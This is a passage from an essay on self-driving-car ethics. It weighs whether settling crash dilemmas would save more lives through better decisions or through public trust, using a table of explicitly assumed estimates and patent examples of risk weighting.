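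### Whether unsettled dilemmas slow adoption

Leaving dilemmas unsettled could also cause delay if people refuse to accept cars whose priorities they don't know or don't like. Goodall makes this argument in reply to those who think the overall benefits outweigh any risk from an unethical car. He says that people don't judge technologies only by the number of deaths, and that they fear nuclear accidents far more than traffic. If the aim is to save lives, developers have to earn the public's trust by making cars behave acceptably. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a more recent study of moral judgement in traffic, also suggests that ethical settings may foster trust.

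Surveys give this some support, since people say they would be reluctant to buy a car that might sacrifice them. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) lists this conflict as an obstacle to adoption. But their reluctance is a reason to worry about one particular answer, that the car should sacrifice its passengers, and announcing that answer could make adoption harder. *Freewheeling* suggests that companies may dismiss trolley cases partly because any clear policy would attract criticism, as Mercedes discovered. It quotes Joshua Greene's point that people will criticise a car that protects its passengers for devaluing other lives, and a car that saves the most people for being willing to kill its passengers.

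People's behaviour since then is better evidence than their survey answers. Hubbard reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there. Passengers took these rides even though Waymo's public descriptions don't explain how its cars would divide an unavoidable risk. This counts against the idea that most people will refuse to use self-driving cars until someone has settled the dilemmas. It doesn't show that pedestrians, voters and regulators are equally relaxed, or that they would remain so after a widely publicised death.

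### Putting the numbers together

The table below estimates how many lives a settled answer would save each year if self-driving cars did all the driving in the United States. The low column uses Templeton's guess about frequency and the high column uses Schwartz's. The next two inputs are illustrative values, because measurements are lacking:

| Quantity | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven a year | 3.2 trillion | 3.2 trillion | Measured |
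| Miles per real choice | 100 billion | 12 billion | Assumed |
| Real choices a year | 32 | 267 | Calculated |
| Share in which the answer changes what the car does | 5 percent | 50 percent | Assumed |
| Lives saved each time it does | 0.5 | 2 | Assumed |
| Lives saved a year | about 1 | 267 | Calculated |

Templeton's figure of 12 deaths per billion miles gives an estimated 38,400 deaths a year with human drivers. If self-driving cars reduced this by 80 percent, they would save 30,720 lives a year, or 84 a day, and 7,680 people would still die each year. Waymo and IIHS found roughly that reduction in injury crashes in a few cities, so applying it to deaths in the whole country is an assumption.

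Delaying the whole changeover by one day would therefore lead to about 84 more deaths. In the low case, ten years of better decisions in dilemmas would save eight people, which would justify a delay of about two hours. In the high case, they would save 2,670 people, which would justify a delay of about a month, still far short of years.

Making ordinary driving worse could also cancel the benefit. The settled answer would cause more deaths than it prevented if it increased the remaining deaths by more than 0.01 percent in the low case or 3.5 percent in the high case. The 2 percent limit in the earlier example lies within this range, so Basl and Behrends's warning about training on crashes could be decisive or unimportant, depending on inputs that nobody has measured.

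Settling the dilemmas could affect more lives through public trust than through better decisions. If it brought full adoption forward by one month, it would save about 2,560 people, nearly as many as ten years of better decisions would save in the high case. If announcing the answer caused a backlash that delayed adoption by a month, the same number would die. The evidence doesn't show which is more likely, and the effect could also be close to zero.

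The largest source of uncertainty in the table is how often an answer would change what the car does, which differs by a factor of ten between the columns. It is also the easiest to reduce, because simulations can measure it without billions of miles of driving.

The same risk weights could save more lives in ordinary traffic. If better weights prevented 4 percent of the remaining deaths, they would save 307 people a year, more than the high estimate for dilemmas. Goodall gives an example from a patent on lane position. A car travelling between a large truck and a small car might move closer to the small car, because hitting it would do less harm overall. Over millions of miles, this would shift some risk from truck drivers to people in small cars, without anyone's consent.

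Another patent, obtained by Google, describes a car waiting behind a truck that hides a traffic light. Moving into the next lane would give the car a better view but bring small risks. In the patent's example, hitting a pedestrian counts as 100,000 points and has a probability of 0.001 percent, so it adds 1 point to the risk of moving. A collision with a large truck counts as 5,000 points at 0.01 percent, which adds half a point. These numbers are illustrative, but a real car needs numbers of this kind every time it changes lanes.
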